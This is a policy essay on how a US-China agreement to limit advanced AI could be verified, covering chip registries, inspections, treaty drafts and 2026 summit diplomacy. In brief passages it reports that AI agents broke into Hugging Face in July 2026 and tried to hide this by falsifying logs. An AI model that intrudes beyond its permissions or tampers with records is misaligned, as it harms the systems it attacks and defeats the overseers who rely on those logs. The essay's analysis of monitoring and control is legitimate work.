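Software is easy to copy and hide, so most ideas for checking an AI agreement start with the chips.

| Method | What it can detect | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips that disappear between the factory and their declared owner | Chips sold before the registry began, and chips from secret factories |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Large data centres | Small sites, sites that look like ordinary industry, and the purpose of any site |
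| Data-centre inspection | How many chips a site has and how they are connected | Undeclared sites, and work that looks like ordinary business |
| Records of training runs | Runs larger than the developer declared | Work on unrecorded chips, and advances that need little computing power |

A registry would give every advanced chip an identity at the factory and require its owner to report each sale or move. Inspectors could then check whether a data centre held the chips registered to it. The method suits an industry with so few factories, but it is starting late. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were as good as an H100, they would be enough for four training runs of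 10²⁶ operations at once.

Large AI projects are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A site with 32,000 chips draws roughly 45 megawatts, including cooling, as much as some 37,000 American homes. Satellites can spot the buildings, the cooling equipment and the new power lines. But an aluminium smelter uses several times as much power, so a government could hide a data centre inside an industrial complex. A site with 1,000 chips would use less electricity than many hospitals.

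Inspectors could check the cables in a data centre as well as the chips. Training a large model usually requires very fast links between thousands of chips, whereas answering customers' questions does not. An agreement could therefore let companies keep their chips but limit the links. The distinction between training and serving customers is weakening, though, because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems repeatedly and rewarding its successes. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which looks a lot like serving customers.

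Yonadav Shavit worked out how inspectors could check training itself in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The scheme has three steps:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a trace of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of the data and settings that produced those weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the traces, and repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the developer's record gives the same result.

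Inspectors can detect forbidden work by checking a small random sample of a developer's chips. If the developer uses a fraction *f* of its chips for forbidden work and inspectors examine *n* at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 300 checks, inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching a developer who misuses 1 per cent of its chips, whether it owns ten thousand or a million. If it misuses only 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to 26 per cent. If it keeps the forbidden work on chips the inspectors don't know about, the chance is zero, so the checks depend on how complete the chip registry is.

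AI systems might also tamper with the records. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Developers would have to store the records where neither their staff nor their models could change them.

Inspection could also expose secrets, as it could in nuclear arms control. An American company would not want Chinese inspectors to see its training data, and it would have good reason to fear theft. The X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory offers a model, because it measured the one thing the treaty required and revealed little else. The equivalent for AI would be a sealed computer that repeated part of a training run and reported only whether the record of that run was true. Both governments would have to trust the computer, and checking a computer for hidden functions is much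 harder than checking an X-ray machine.

### Counting missiles and judging software

Once American satellites had counted the Soviet missile silos, the number was useful for years. AI models are harder to count because they are files, which can be copied at almost no cost. They are also hard to identify from the hardware they run on. Of two data centres with the same chips, cables and power bills, one might hold a customer-service system and the other the most dangerous model in the world.

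After a 1972 agreement limited their missile launchers, the United States and the Soviet Union fitted their missiles with more warheads. A limit on chips would similarly lead developers to look for ways to get more from each chip. The problem was milder with missiles, because a missile could physically carry only so many warheads, whereas nobody knows how much more efficient AI training could become.

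Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, so that governments could ban the former without restricting the latter. That is plausible for a separate government programme, but not for a company that develops and sells its models on the same chips. If the company's AI systems were doing the research, an outsider would see a software company using its own product. Inspectors would also need to know where superintelligence begins, and experts do not agree on that.

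Governments could avoid the question by banning all training runs above a low size limit, whatever their purpose. Such a ban would be fairly easy to check, since any large run would violate it. The INF Treaty had the same advantage because it eliminated a whole class of missiles, so any such missile was a violation. But a low limit would also stop a company from training a large model to find new drugs, so it would give up the main attraction of Katzke and Futerman's idea.

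### A treaty that protects the cheater

A country that secretly kept nuclear weapons after a disarmament treaty would have had an advantage over the countries that complied, but one that secretly built a superintelligence might lose control of it. Leaders who believed this would have a reason to keep an agreement not to build one, even if they could break it without being caught.

Suppose a government values a controlled superintelligence of its own at 100, a loss of control at −1,000 and keeping the agreement at 0. If *q* is the chance that it loses control, cheating without being caught is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q*.

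| Chance of losing control | Value of undetected cheating |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | −10 |
| 5 per cent | 45 |
| 1 per cent | 89 |

With these values, a government that puts the danger above about 9 per cent will not cheat even without inspectors. One that puts it at 1 per cent will cheat unless inspectors are likely to catch it. A secret project might also be more dangerous than an open one, because fewer people could point out its mistakes.

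This is an advantage over nuclear arms control, but a fragile one. Both governments have to share the fear. If only one does, it will keep the agreement while the other cheats, so the fearful one will want inspections as strict as any in the Cold War. Each also has to believe that the other is afraid, because the game is a trust dilemma at best. Safety research could also undermine the agreement. In the table, progress that cut the danger from 10 to 5 per cent would make cheating attractive, and leaders who wanted to cheat might convince themselves too early that this progress had been made.

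A government could be terrified of superintelligence and still want the most capable AI system it thought it could control. It might also overestimate what it could control.

Xi Jinping told Trump at the White House in September that AI development should always be "under human control". Trump had previously called warnings of catastrophe a "hoax", and said before the meeting that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. By November he was telling other leaders that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. A treaty that relied on fear of AI would require more fear in Washington than these remarks show. It would also require better evidence that Beijing is afraid, because the leader of a country that trails the United States may have other reasons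 to endorse control.

Some Americans in the industry sound closer to Xi than to Trump. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

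### Proposals for a treaty

The most detailed draft agreement comes from MIRI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². They would also move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into sites that inspectors could watch, and ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify.

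The figure of 16 chips makes sense given the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. At 400 trillion operations a second each, 16 chips would take about five years to reach it, while a thousand hidden chips would take about a month. The draft therefore depends on finding nearly every large group of chips, including smuggled ones, and the limits would have to fall as algorithms improved.

Enforcement would begin with diplomatic and economic pressure. If members had credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence anyway, they could take "protective actions" to stop it, with force as a last resort. This has the same dangers as deterrence by sabotage, although a country would at least know in advance what it had agreed not to do.

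The plan would require large sacrifices. It would cap the computing power used to train a model at about a twentieth of what outsiders think OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Companies could keep selling the models they had but could not train bigger ones, and much of the investment in new data centres would lose its purpose. Researchers would face legal limits on what they could study. Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for this. In 2025 they thought the plan was technically workable if adopted then, but warned that advances in AI, of which there have been many since, could weaken it.

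In *A Global Convention to Govern the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests a much smaller first step. The United States would promise that, when AI crosses an agreed threshold of capability, the country will pause frontier development for a month and call an international convention. The convention would draft treaties on the problems that an intelligence explosion would bring.

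A month's pause would do American companies little harm, and the United States would be making a promise only about its own laboratories, so nobody would have to inspect China first. But the pause would postpone most of the difficulty. Someone would have to declare that AI had crossed the threshold while companies argued that it had not. Nuclear negotiations took years, so a month would be very short. The proposal would work better if diplomats had drafted the treaties beforehand.

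Dario Amodei's plan to slow AI development without stopping it falls between the two. It would require countries to give up less than MIRI's draft would, but a limit on the pace of development is harder to verify than a ban. Inspectors would have to measure how fast AI was improving, and better algorithms can speed up that improvement without any new chips.

### The Washington summit

The United States and China have so far reached only limited agreement on AI. Officials from the two countries first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House put this in a written statement and that an official Chinese summary echoed it.

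The United States and China returned to the subject of AI in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had set up a dialogue on AI during the talks and held its first session (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

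Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement during Xi's visit to Washington that week. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, so the dialogue is not specifically about AI far more capable than humans. The next exchange would take place by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

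Neither leader agreed to slow down. Trump told reporters the next day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead at one to two years, longer than most outside estimates, and said a country in the lead should not open its technology to others. On 29 September he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones.

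He made that remark five days after meeting Xi. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* summarises a social media post from a branch of China's state broadcaster, which suggests that Chinese negotiators had more ambitious plans for the next session. They wanted the two countries to agree on what counted as a major risk and what model behaviour counted as serious loss of control. They also wanted rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would happen to a country that failed to report.

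The incident channel cannot do much until someone answers these questions. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that an AI agent that broke into websites in either country might qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, thought the governments would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

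Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The need for this was evident in July, when OpenAI took days to connect its own agents to the attack. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, the US government could not have warned China during those days, when a warning would have mattered most.

### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before their release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Exchanging test methods would be useful because governments that tested models in the same way could at least argue about the same results, and they would need common tests for any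 agreement on the pace of AI development.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This would cover far more than the nuclear statement of 2024, but it is less well documented. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems. The Chinese news agency's version, which Rediff (2026) presents alongside Bessent's, was as general as the ministry's.

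Bessent did not explain how much a human would have to do. A commander might approve every strike, or approve a whole operation and leave the strikes to software. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be extremely hard because a satellite can photograph a drone but cannot show whether an officer on the ground chose its target. In wartime, an officer with seconds to decide might also approve whatever the software recommended. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army is using AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies. An army with that aim will be tempted to leave its officers very little time.

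Speaking about the meeting, Trump announced "joint guardrails" and said that both he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", a change from September. But he also repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent told CNBC that the ban on autonomous military action had nothing to do with competition, and that the United States "must stay ahead".

Less is known about the working-level dialogue, which was separate from the leaders' meeting. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed the dialogue's next session for 27 November. It is unclear whether the session took place that day and, if so, what the officials agreed. Trump said around the end of the month that he expected to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

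### A hotline or a limit

Some people have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, and the two do have a similar purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the 1963 hotline for a selfish reason, to avoid stumbling into a war, and it required neither trust nor limits on weapons. Similarly, if an AI agent attacked a power grid without orders, the country attacked might take it for an act of war unless it quickly received an explanation.

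The hotline was simpler to set up than a channel for AI incidents would be. American and Soviet negotiators signed the agreement in June 1963, and the link was working by the end of August. Each leader already knew what a nuclear crisis was and commanded the forces involved. In an AI incident, a private company may be the only one that knows what happened, and it may find out late. It may also be reluctant to let its government tell a rival government about a weakness in its systems. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well it protects sensitive information.

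*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments should get into the habit of talking before they need to, which is probably the best argument for the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. The Soviet Union likewise accepted limits on its missiles only after it had roughly matched the United States.

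The hotline is only partly encouraging as a precedent. The partial test ban followed within weeks, but governments could already detect atmospheric tests from abroad, and another nine years passed before the superpowers limited their missiles. The US-China dialogue has not limited any training runs or chips, and Trump has said he does not want it to. If either government changed its mind, the first signs would probably be undramatic steps, such as an agreed definition of serious loss of control, a law requiring companies to report incidents, and a shared count of advanced chips.
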